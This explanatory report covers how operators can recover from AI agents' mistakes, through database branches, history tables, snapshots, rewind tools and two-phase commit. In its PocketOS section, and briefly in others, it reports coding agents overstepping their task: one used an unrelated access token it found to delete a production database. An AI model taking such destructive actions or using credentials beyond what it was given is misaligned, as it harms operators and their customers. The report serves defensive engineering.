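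Git4Data detects conflicts at the level of whole rows. If the agent corrects a customer's postcode on its branch while a clerk updates the phone number in the live table, the two edits conflict although both are right. Keeping the live row loses the new postcode, and taking the branch's row loses the new phone number, so aborting is the safest policy for unattended merges. A merge can also miss a real conflict. Suppose a company needs at least one of two engineers on call. The agent takes Ana off the rota on its branch while Ben takes himself off in the live table. These are different rows, so the merge succeeds and nobody is on call. The checks the agent ran on its branch therefore have to run again on the merged result before the merge commits.

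Branches suit work that takes several attempts. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent adding loyalty tiers to a customer table. The agent adds the column on one branch and fills in the tiers on a second. Nearly every customer ends up in the lowest tier, so the agent abandons the second branch, starts a third from the first, and merges the third after the tests pass.

Their measurements show that current products offer either fast branching or fast queries, but not both. Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, barely slowed ordinary reads and writes, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt, a database modelled on Git, to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Slow branch creation is acceptable when an operator gives each task one branch and has a person review it, but not when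 a search tries thousands of alternatives.

### Soft deletion and history tables

With soft deletion, the application marks a row as deleted and hides it, and a clean-up job permanently removes it some weeks later. Until then, clearing the mark undoes the deletion. However, every query has to leave out the hidden rows, and a developer who forgets this in one report will count customers who have left. Soft deletion protects only against deletions that go through the application. An agent that can send its own SQL commands to the database can delete the row outright or drop the whole table.

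A history table covers edits as well. Each time a row changes, the database copies the old version into the history table, with the time and the account responsible. A trigger, which is code that the database runs at every change, can do the copying without relying on the agent. This adds a write to each change and takes up storage. Triggers can also miss changes. For example, PostgreSQL's TRUNCATE command, which empties a whole table, doesn't fire row-level triggers. Several agents often share one database account, so the history should also record which run made each change. Otherwise, nobody can later tell one agent's writes from another's.

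### Restoring to a point in time

Operators use point-in-time restore when damage spreads over many tables or removes them. They keep a full copy of the database, perhaps made each night, and archive the log of later changes. To restore the data, the database loads the copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment. This works whatever the agent did, as long as the copy and the log survive.

The main weakness of restoring a database to an earlier state is that it discards correct changes along with the wrong ones. Suppose an agent sets 300 prices wrongly in an online shop at 10:00, and somebody notices at 14:00. The shop takes 60 orders an hour. Restoring the database to 9:59 corrects the prices but deletes 240 orders. The payment provider still has the customers' money, and the shop has no record of what they bought.

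An operator can avoid this by restoring the old data to a separate database and copying only the 300 old prices into the live one. The live database stays in service and keeps its orders. But the operator has to know which rows were wrong, which is easy for 300 prices and hard when an agent has spent an afternoon changing data in a dozen tables.

### Rewind, repair, replay

It is also possible to restore everything and then put the good work back. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built this for an e-mail server, with human administrators in mind. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter and the server loses mail for hours. An ordinary restore brings back the old mailboxes but drops all the mail that has arrived since. Their tool works in three steps:

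- Rewind: it returns the server's whole disk to a state from before the mistake.
- Repair: the administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else.
- Replay: it repeats every request that users and other mail servers have made since.

The replay relies on a program that sits in front of the e-mail server and logs each request before the server handles it. The log records what the user asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did, because repeating the server's changes would bring the error back. The repair before the replay is also necessary, because a repeatable fault would otherwise happen again. The University of Washington lecture notes *undo & selective replay* make this point about software bugs and human mistakes generally. Likewise, an agent that gets the same instructions and the same misleading document may well make the same mistake.

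A replay may change things users have already seen. The tool compares each replayed response with a record of the original, and if a message has disappeared, it puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a user deleted a message after reading text that has now changed, the tool cancels the deletion and tells the user, since the reason for deleting it may no longer hold. If the server had rejected a message and notified the sender, the tool doesn't deliver it on replay, because nobody knows what the sender did next. Brown and Patterson therefore had the server delay its final rejection notice, typically for four hours, so that an administrator could fix the fault before the sender reacted.

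The tool's overhead was modest. It added 62 to 484 milliseconds to a typical session, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. Recovery was slow. Rewinding the 10,000-user system took almost ten minutes, and replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests had first arrived at peak load. At that rate, replaying four hours of peak traffic would take about three hours, during which new mail waits and users can only read. Most of the delay came from reconnecting for each request, which better engineering could reduce.

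The storage server could restore an old snapshot in 8 seconds, but doing so destroyed all later snapshots. Brown and Patterson chose a slower method that saved the current state first, which added to the rewind time but let the administrator undo the rewind. Anyone restoring a database after an agent's mistake should also save the current state first, because the first guess about when the damage began is often wrong.

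Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and found that it made the e-mail service more dependable, but that parts of its behaviour needed improvement.

Every tool call already passes through an agent's runtime, so the runtime could keep a log of this kind. Replaying an agent's calls is less safe than replaying users' requests, though, because the agent chooses each call after reading the results of earlier ones. If the repair changes a result, the calls that followed it may no longer make sense. It would be sensible to replay what people did and let the agent restart its task from the repaired state.

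### Undoing one agent's writes

Most operators have no replay system, and many mistakes are too small to justify restoring everything. If the history table records which run made each change, the operator can undo that run alone. For each row the run changed, a program compares the current value with the value the run left. If they match, it restores the older value. If they differ, the row has changed since the run, and the program should leave it for a person to decide. The program can delete rows the run created, unless other rows now refer to them. It should do all this in one short transaction, which the history table records like any other, so an operator can undo it too.

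In the shop, 280 of the 300 prices might still be the ones the agent wrote, and the program corrects them immediately. Staff have changed the other 20, perhaps because they noticed the error, so a person reviews those. Unlike a full restore, this keeps the 240 orders, but some of them contain the wrong price. Comparing rows won't find those orders unless the program accounts for the fact that orders copy their prices from the product table. Databases rarely log reads, so their logs don't usually show who relied on a wrong value. The operator has to work that out from the application, and then decide whether to honour the price or write to the customer.

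### The PocketOS deletion

All of these methods need the old data to exist somewhere. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. As far as the company's founder could tell, the agent also deleted the recent backups. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

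The company's fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by its founder, Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole Railway account. The agent sent one request to Railway's programming interface, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

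Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too. Crane restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

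Crane wrote that post before the recovery, and reports based on it describe three months of lost data. Later accounts agree that the data came back. Crane announced the recovery that weekend. Leib's report for ABC News, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), quotes him and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. These reports all rely on statements from the two companies, but Crane had been Railway's fiercest critic and had little reason to exaggerate its success. The 30 minutes do not include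 the roughly two days in which PocketOS's customers worked without their records.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, but the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so Crane had no way to know that a usable copy existed. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to every method of deletion and to the backups.

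Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including one limited to a single project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also blames Cursor, which promises in its documentation to provide guardrails against destructive commands. When asked to explain the deletion, the model wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected, and it quoted its instruction against destructive Git commands. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the instruction was in place and did not prevent the deletion.

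### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

Other agents have deleted work on a similar scale. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a hosted database and its snapshots. Madden writes for Prisma, which sells database tools, and blames the tools that agents use more than the agents.

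In both the PocketOS deletion and the one Madden mentions, a design fault let the same credential destroy the data and destroy or hide the copies. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't reach any credential that could delete it. Reachable credentials include every token and password in files the agent can read, even those nobody gave it, such as the token the PocketOS agent used. An operator can check for this risk by searching the agent's machine for credentials and finding out what each one could delete.

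Backups should be kept in a separate account, and the program that makes them should be able to add copies but not delete or overwrite them. A deletion delay should cover the backups as well as the data. The agent shouldn't have permission to shorten that delay, delete the history table or switch off the table's triggers. Restoring an old copy over the live database also destroys data, so a person or a separate program should hold the credential for restoring. If a person holds it, recovery is slower because that person has to be available.

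Keeping backups in a separate account with the same supplier may still not be enough. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion under management, though no AI agent was involved (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, 2024). Copies in other Google regions didn't protect the fund, which recovered its data from a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, so even customers with careful backups at Railway would have had trouble reaching them for a time.

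## Restoring files, processes and virtual machines

A database logs the old value of each row it changes, but most other parts of a computer keep no such record. When an agent overwrites a file, upgrades a software package or stops a server, the operator can restore the earlier state only from a copy saved in advance. Some methods save only files, while others also save the state of running programs. Restoring the files but not the running programs can leave the machine in a state it was never in.

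### Copy-on-write

The fast methods all rely on copy-on-write, in which two copies share the same storage until one of them changes. A disk stores files in blocks, often 4 KB each. To take a snapshot, the filesystem saves its current list of which blocks belong to which file, without copying the blocks. When a program later changes a file, the filesystem writes the new content to an unused block and keeps the old block for the snapshot. To restore the snapshot, it goes back to the saved list.

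Suppose a project folder holds 2 GB and an agent changes one word in a 300 KB file. A full copy of the folder takes 2 GB. A copy-on-write snapshot takes about 4 KB if the agent's tool overwrites the word in place, or 300 KB if the tool rewrites the whole file, as many editors do. The snapshot grows as more of the live files change. A disk failure would destroy both the snapshot and the live files because they share most of their blocks, so the snapshot isn't a backup.

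Operating systems treat memory the same way, in units called pages. A process (a running program) can fork, or create a duplicate of itself. The two share all their pages at first, and the system copies a page only when one of them writes to it.

### What each method saves

Version control, usually Git, stores a version of every tracked file at each commit. An agent's snapshots can go into a separate "shadow" repository, which leaves the project's own history unchanged. Git skips files that match the project's ignore rules, and these often include passwords, local databases and test data.

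A filesystem snapshot, which Btrfs and LVM provide on Linux, covers every file on a volume, including files Git doesn't track, but it doesn't save running programs.

A process checkpoint saves a running program, including its memory, its threads and the list of files it has open. CRIU, the usual Linux tool, records which files were open but not their contents, so the operator has to save the files separately.

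A whole-machine snapshot saves all of a virtual machine's memory. The disk needs a separate snapshot, which products such as E2B, a service that runs agents in virtual machines, take at the same time. Together, the two snapshots cover everything inside the machine, including much that the agent never touched.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with their own faster method in *DeltaBox*. The ranges in the table below are their rough figures, for which they describe no measurement, and the single numbers are averages from their tests.

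| Method | Saving | Restoring | Storage per snapshot | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree (a second checked-out copy) | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Grows with the files | Ignored files, running programs |
| Plain copy of a folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | The whole folder | Running programs, other folders |
| Docker commit and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | The changed layer | Running programs |
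| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Changed blocks | Running programs, other volumes |
| CRIU with copies of changed files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s | Changed memory and files | Programs and files outside the checkpoint |
| Firecracker virtual machine with a disk snapshot | 0.65 s | 2.57 s | Changed memory and blocks | Nothing inside the machine |
| E2B virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Changed memory and blocks | Nothing inside the machine |
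| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Changed memory and blocks | Files outside the project folder |

None of these methods can undo changes outside the machine. The ranges are reliable only to an order of magnitude. For Firecracker, the software that runs many agents' virtual machines, Dong and colleagues give a restore time of 120 to 700 ms, but restores in their own test averaged 2.57 seconds. Their set-up saved only the changes since the previous snapshot, so it had to merge a chain of snapshots before each restore.

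### How DeltaBox works

Dong and colleagues, who work mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, found that little changes between one step and the next. In recorded coding runs, a step changed on average 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox saves only those changes, and it does so while the agent waits for the model's next answer:

1. The agent's process finishes its action, so that no file is half-written.
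2. The process forks, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template.
3. DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer.
4. In the background, CRIU writes the changed memory to disk, in case DeltaBox has to drop the template later.
5. DeltaBox registers the files and the memory as one checkpoint. If the machine crashes before this step, no restore can select the unfinished checkpoint.

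To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches to the file layers of the chosen checkpoint and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint. DeltaBox does not send it commands until both the files and the memory are in place.

The standard Linux layered filesystem can't change its layers while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues wrote a version that can. A program with an open file switches to the right version of that file the next time it uses it. A forked process would also inherit half-open network connections to the model's provider, so a separate program holds those connections and is not rolled back.

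The tests replayed recorded attempts to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. In each run, the agent searched for a fix over 30 rounds, saving an average of 26.4 checkpoints and restoring earlier states 27.8 times. DeltaBox ran in a virtual machine with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. Saving a checkpoint took 10.83 ms, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model. Restoring took 1.86 ms from a template and 9.29 ms from the copy on disk. Over a whole search, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time needed by the model and tools, while E2B added 64 to 86%. Dong and colleagues ran E2B on their own server, so its commercial service may perform differently.

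This speed matters for searches that go back at almost every round and for training runs that start many copies of one machine. An operator who rolls back once a week can wait half a second. The time it takes to save is a bigger concern because it is added at every step. At E2B's 1.07 seconds, 200 checkpoints add about three and a half minutes to a session.

Templates take up memory, and without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can therefore drop old templates and restore from the disk copies instead. It is also fast partly because it saves less than a whole-machine snapshot does. Parallel attempts share one virtual machine, and DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the project folder it manages, so a package the agent installs elsewhere would remain after a rollback.

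### When only the files go back

A partial restore can leave some of an agent's changes in place. In a hypothetical example, an agent is changing a small web shop on a test machine, and the operator has a snapshot of the project folder from before the work began. The agent renames a column in the test database from `price` to `unit_price` and edits the code to match. It then upgrades a payment library, installed outside the project folder, from version 2 to version 3 and starts the web server. The new code miscalculates tax, so the operator restores the folder.

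| Part | After restoring the folder | After restoring the whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Old, expects `price` | Old, expects `price` |
| Test database, stored elsewhere | Still has `unit_price` | Has `price` |
| Payment library | Version 3 | Version 2 |
| Web server | Still running the new code from memory | Not running, as before |
| Connection to the payment company's test service | Still open | Gone on this machine; the company keeps its records |

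The shop's web pages still work because the running server and the database both use the new column name. The automated tests fail because each test starts a fresh program from the old code, which queries a column that no longer exists. An agent that reads those errors may try to fix code that was correct. Restarting the server breaks the web pages too, because the server then loads the old code.

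An operator with only file snapshots has to stop every program the agent started, restore the files, reinstall the old packages, rebuild the test database and restart the server, either by hand or by script. Dong and colleagues measured a similar method, which copied the files back, restarted the agent's program and repeated its earlier commands. A restore took 14.2 seconds on average, with 4% of that time spent copying files, 45% restarting and reloading, and 51% repeating commands.

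Restoring a whole machine avoids the mismatch inside it but creates one between the machine and everything outside it. A restored program may hold a connection that the other side closed an hour ago, so it has to reconnect. It may also repeat a payment it has already made.

### Restoring the agent's context

The agent's context also has to match its files. Restoring only the files leaves the context describing edits that no longer exist. Google warns users of Gemini CLI, a terminal coding agent, that if they revert only the code, they may have to tell the model that the files have changed. Restoring only the context removes the agent's record of actions it really took, as with the paid invoice that looks unpaid.

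*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores an agent's files and context together and lets the agent decide when. Before each model call, its runtime layer records the messages in the context and commits the project folder to a Git repository kept outside that folder. The agent has one tool that lists earlier checkpoints and another that returns to a chosen one. To go back, the agent must write a note about the failed attempt, for example which assumptions proved wrong and what to try instead. AgentRewind then restores the files, cuts the context back to the same point and inserts the note, along with any earlier ones. It rebuilds the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again, so their outside effects don't happen twice.

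Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first one that fails. The agent can keep trying until it fails the same requirement five times in a row. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement.

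| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind: files, context and note | 87.8% | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% | Not tested |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% | Not tested |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% | Not tested |

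Restoring the context but not the files did worse than not rolling back. Restoring both without a note also did worse, probably because nothing stopped the agent from repeating its mistake. Restoring the files but keeping the whole context did only slightly better than not rolling back. These results are a reason for builders to restore files and context together, with a note.

One task shows the benefit of going back only part of the way. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomical image files, then build a catalogue of the files without altering six deliberately damaged ones. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent that carried on tried to recreate the damaged files, but its copies didn't match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its finished repairs every time, and none of its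 26 attempts met all the requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it built the catalogue. This kept the repairs and restored the six files, and its note warned against the setting.

These results probably overstate the method's benefit. Zhuang and colleagues built the benchmark, and many of its tasks involve operations that destroy data. The agent also learns from the checker that its work is wrong and roughly why, whereas in ordinary use nobody may notice for days. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that Zhuang's team did not write, AgentRewind solved 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for carrying on without rewinding, a difference of four tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench, AgentRewind's lead over starting again in completed tasks was not statistically significant.

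AgentRewind restores only the project folder. Running programs and outside services keep their state, and so does the project's own Git history if the repository sits at the top of the folder. The agent writes the note and may leave out something important, so a runtime should use its own log to add a list of every outside effect since the checkpoint.

### What coding agents restore

Most coding agents now have an undo feature, and their makers document what it covers. The best known is rewind in Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's Gemini CLI has two, `/rewind` and a separate feature described in *Checkpointing*. The table also includes the undo features of the agent in Cursor's editor, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Nous Research's Hermes Agent.

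| Tool | When it saves | What a restore covers | What a restore leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Edits by the agent's file-editing tools | Shell-command changes, most edits by subagents, linked files, most manual edits |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | During the session | Edits by the agent's file-editing tools | Shell-command changes, manual edits |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Before a tool modifies files, if the user has switched it on | All project files | Anything outside the project |
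| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | The agent's changes | Manual edits |
| Copilot CLI | At each user prompt | The whole workspace, including shell-command changes and manual edits | Anything outside the workspace |
| Hermes Agent | Before file edits and destructive terminal commands | Project files | The user's own edits, unless the user asks for a full restore |

Tools that track only the agent's edits can undo them without disturbing the user's work, but they miss changes made by shell commands. Restoring a snapshot of the whole workspace undoes those changes, but also any edits the user has made since the snapshot. GitHub warns that a rewind deletes every file created since the snapshot, whether or not Git tracks it. Hermes Agent tries to combine the two approaches. It saves a checkpoint before terminal commands that it recognises as destructive, such as one that rewrites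 a file in place, and by default a restore keeps the user's edits.

The gap in coverage is serious because coding agents do much of their work through the shell, such as deleting a folder, moving files or running a script that rewrites fifty files. Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build their own agents has the same limit. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists three tools whose changes the toolkit tracks, and the shell is not among them.

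Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI, in June 2026. *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an agent that ran a command to edit many files at once. The command opened each file for writing, which emptied it, before reading its contents. About 54 source files lost their contents, and the undo button didn't restore them. This is one user's account, but the same kind of failure can be expected wherever undo doesn't cover shell commands.

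A restore can also skip files that the tool does track. Claude Code doesn't restore linked files, including those that some package managers link into a project, and warns the user how many it skipped. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Users can restore the code, the conversation or both. The AgentRewind results suggest restoring both in most cases, then telling the agent in a sentence what went wrong.

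Some products' checkpoints cover more. Salesforce documents that its Agentforce coding tool saves a checkpoint after every tool use, including commands. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint includes the conversation and connected databases as well as the files. Replit can do this because it hosts the databases and the files together.

A separate tool can fill the gap for shell commands. doover is an early open-source program, at version 0.1.0, that works with Claude Code. Before each shell command runs, it analyses the command and compares it with 66 rules about what common commands destroy:

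- For a known destructive command, such as deleting a folder, doover saves exactly the affected files, even outside the project.
- For a script or a command that it can't analyse, it saves the current working folder and records that the coverage is uncertain.
- For a command that acts on a remote system, such as dropping a database table, it only records that no local copy can undo it.

The developer of doover measured about 4 ms per command when there is nothing to save, and about 0.19 ms for each file it has to save. A snapshot stops after 5 seconds by default, so on those figures it would cover about 26,000 files. Projects with many installed packages can easily exceed that. When a snapshot is incomplete, doover records this and by default won't restore from it. It also won't undo a command if one of the files has changed since the command ran, which protects later work.

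### When to take a snapshot

A system can save checkpoints at every step, only before risky calls, or at the start and end of each task. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI save once per prompt, which suits a person who types a new request every few minutes but works poorly for long unattended runs. If an agent works for three hours on one prompt and makes a mistake at the end, the only checkpoint is three hours old.

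Saving only before risky calls takes fewer snapshots than saving at every step, but the runtime has to identify the risky calls, and shell commands are hard to classify. Saving at every step avoids this problem, with an overhead that depends on whether the snapshots cover only files or memory too.

For a project with 2 GB of files and a program that uses 500 MB of memory, saving full copies at every step of a 200-step session would take 500 GB. If each step changes the same shares as in Dong and colleagues' coding runs, it changes about 100 KB of files and 61 MB of memory. Copy-on-write file snapshots for the whole session then take about 20 MB, and memory snapshots take about 12 GB. A single build that writes 300 MB of output would take more space than all the file snapshots, so the operator should exclude build folders from the snapshots, since the agent can recreate them.

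In Dong and colleagues' tests, 77% of the checkpoints followed steps that only read something, such as searching for a word. DeltaBox can skip those checkpoints and rerun the steps after a restore. In the example, that would leave 46 checkpoints, with memory snapshots taking up between 3 GB and the original 12 GB. The saving is uncertain because the next checkpoint also has to include memory that changed during the skipped steps.

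For most operators, it is sensible to snapshot the files after every step that may have written something, and the whole machine at the start of each task and before package upgrades or scripts that nobody has read. The runtime should wait until no tool is running before it takes a snapshot, so that it doesn't save a half-written file. It should also keep the last snapshot in which the tests passed for longer than the rest, because people often notice a mistake only after the recent snapshots have been deleted.

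Like backups, the snapshots have to be out of the agent's reach. Gemini CLI's shadow repository and doover's store are both in the user's home folder, where an agent that runs shell commands under that user's account can normally delete them. Running the agent inside a virtual machine and taking the snapshots from outside removes that risk.

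## Why messages, payments and outside calls cannot be rolled back

Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can reset everything inside the machine, but it cannot recall an e-mail the machine sent after the snapshot. Rollback needs a saved copy of the state and control over it, and the operator has neither for an outside recipient's mailbox. Restoring the machine may also delete the operator's own record of the message.

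Suppose an agent books the last room in a small hotel at 10:00, and at 10:30 the operator restores the agent's machine to its state at 9:55. The hotel now has a booking that doesn't appear in the operator's records. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) calls the state of several communicating programs consistent if every message that one program has received also appears as sent in its sender's state. By this definition, the hotel and the operator are in an inconsistent state.

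Inside a single system, if a program is rolled back after sending a message, the receiver can be rolled back too. That can force a third program to roll back because it received something from the second, and in the worst case every program returns to its starting point, which engineers call the domino effect. No hotel will restore its database to an earlier state because a customer's agent made a mistake, since that would erase all the bookings other customers have made since then.

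The hotel could cancel the booking instead. But at 10:10 another guest saw that the hotel was full and booked elsewhere. After the cancellation, the hotel's list of free rooms looks as it did at 9:55, but the hotel has lost a sale. Even if the operator owned the hotel and could restore its records, it couldn't bring back that guest. Cooperation between companies can therefore solve the problem of access to records, but it can't reverse what people did while the effect was visible.

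The restore also makes the cancellation harder, because it erases the booking reference stored on the machine. *Always-On Agents* argues that outside commitments must stay traceable to the internal state that authorised them, so the runtime should keep its list of them where a restore won't change it.

### The output commit problem

Engineers who build systems that survive crashes met this limit long before AI agents existed. Their programs save their state regularly and continue from the last saved state after a failure. But restoring a program's state doesn't take back a page it has printed or cash it has dispensed. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the resulting rule that, before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Meeting this rule is called the output commit problem.

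In the 1980s, Strom and Yemini at IBM found a way to meet the rule without stopping the whole system at every message. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a system that lets programs act on a message before logging it to disk. Each message carries a list of the earlier messages it depends on. Suppose program B is about to print a line that depends on the third message B received and the sixth message program A received. B has logged its third message, but A has logged only its first five. If A crashed now, it could lose the sixth message and continue differently, and the printed line would describe something that never happened. The system therefore holds the line back until A has logged its sixth message, while both programs keep computing.

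The same rule applies to confirming incoming messages. If the system confirms an outside device's message and then loses that message in a crash, the device has no reason to send it again. Strom and Yemini therefore hold back these confirmations and warn that this can cause delays and timeouts.

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make a message it has already sent wrong. Suppose an agent e-mails a traveller the name of the hotel it has chosen, and then the machine crashes. The runtime restores a checkpoint from before the choice and calls the model again, but this time the model picks a different hotel, so the e-mail is now wrong. Log-based recovery, one of the methods that Elnozahy and colleagues survey, avoids this by recording every unpredictable event and replaying the record after a crash. For an agent, these events are mainly the model's answers and the results of tool calls.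 The runtime should save both to disk before it sends any message.

This protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. An agent can send a salary list to the wrong person even when the runtime has logged its state perfectly. Software can determine whether a state is recoverable by comparing two lists of numbers, but a log cannot show whether somebody will later want to take the action back. That takes a judgment about the work itself, which is the reason to hold effects in a queue until someone has checked them.

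### Two-phase commit

Strom and Yemini allowed one exception to their rule, for databases that can carry out a transaction and then wait for a final signal. Their system sends such a database the request early. If the request turns out to depend on lost work, the system signals an abort, and the database discards what it did. This wastes a little work after a failure but avoids waiting in the more common case where nothing fails.

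Two-phase commit applies this idea to several parties at once. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, set out the steps. Imagine that the airline, the hotel and the car-rental company in the trip example all supported the protocol, with a program called the coordinator to collect their answers:

1. The airline checks that it can sell the seat, saves on disk what it needs to complete or cancel the sale, and tells the coordinator that it is prepared.
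2. The coordinator asks the hotel and the car company to prepare.
3. Each of them does what the airline did and reports that it is prepared, or it refuses.
4. If all three are prepared, the coordinator records the decision to commit on disk and tells them to commit. If one refuses or takes too long, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

With *N* participants and no failures, this takes 3*N* − 1 messages, or eight here. In the trip example, the car company would have refused at step 3, and the airline and the hotel would have dropped their provisional bookings. The operator would have saved the $45 cancellation fee.

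Until a participant reports that it is prepared, it may refuse for any reason or delay its answer indefinitely, according to the University of Washington's *The Protocol*. After that, it has to wait for the coordinator's decision. If the coordinator fails once everyone has prepared, the participants can't tell whether it decided to commit or abort, and they may have to wait until somebody repairs it. Gray and Lamport propose using several coordinators. With 2*F* + 1 of them, the protocol can continue when *F* have failed, so three coordinators can survive the loss of one. The protocol still needs messages to arrive within a reasonable time.

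Even when every party cooperates, two-phase commit doesn't make an effect reversible. Gray and Lamport require that a participant that has committed stay committed forever. The parties can cancel together before the commit, but the protocol gives them no way to undo it afterwards. If the traveller changed plans a day after a successful commit, the operator would still have to ask the hotel for a cancellation and pay the $45.

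### Why mail servers and web services don't take part

Many databases support two-phase commit. According to PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions*, its commands for preparing a transaction are meant for external transaction management systems, which act as the coordinator. The manual page for *PREPARE TRANSACTION* warns that a prepared transaction keeps its locks, and advises operators without a transaction manager to disable the feature so that nobody prepares a transaction and forgets it.

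A company that runs both the databases and the coordinator can repair the coordinator when it fails. An airline that offered the protocol to the public would have to keep a seat locked until a coordinator it did not control sent a commit or cancel instruction. An agent that prepared a booking and then spent 80 seconds thinking would keep the seat off sale for that time, and one that crashed might do so for days. An attacker could prepare bookings for all 180 seats on a flight and never commit or cancel them.

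Some businesses offer holds that expire instead. A hotel might keep a room until 18:00 and release it if the customer hasn't confirmed. The expiry protects the hotel, but it also means that one booking can succeed while another fails. The agent can confirm the flight at 17:59, try to confirm the hotel at 18:01 and find that the room has gone.

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing e-mail between servers, lets the sending server cancel a message only until the transfer is complete. The sending server names the sender and the recipients, transmits the message and waits for a reply. Once the receiving server has reported success at the end of the message, it must either deliver the message or report that it couldn't. In effect, this reply is the commit, and the standard has no command for withdrawing the message later. Most web services similarly carry out a request before they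 answer.

Delaying the calls doesn't make separate services commit together either. When Atomix releases the e-mails and transfers it has held, one may succeed and the next may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit, and Atomix reports it to the operator. They think software above the tools can't prevent it, because each service commits separately.

### Recalls, refunds and withdrawals

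Some familiar features that look like rollback across the system boundary only restore a record that one company holds. They do not change other people's copies or decisions.

Many workplace mail systems can recall a message from a colleague's mailbox. This works because one organisation runs both mailboxes, so the message never left its systems. The recall restores the mailbox, but the colleague may already have read or forwarded the message. If the message went to another company, the sender can usually only ask that company to delete it.

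A refund returns the money, sometimes less a fee, but it doesn't undo what happened while the customer was without it. If an agent wrongly charges a customer $900 on Monday and refunds it on Thursday, the customer's rent payment may have failed on Tuesday. The refund doesn't cover the landlord's late fee, and the operator may never hear about it.

Deleting a public post removes it from the page where it appeared, but search engines, archives, screenshots and the notification e-mails sent to followers may still contain the text. If a post gives a wrong date or price, visibly correcting it is often better than deleting it, because people who come back to check will find the right one.

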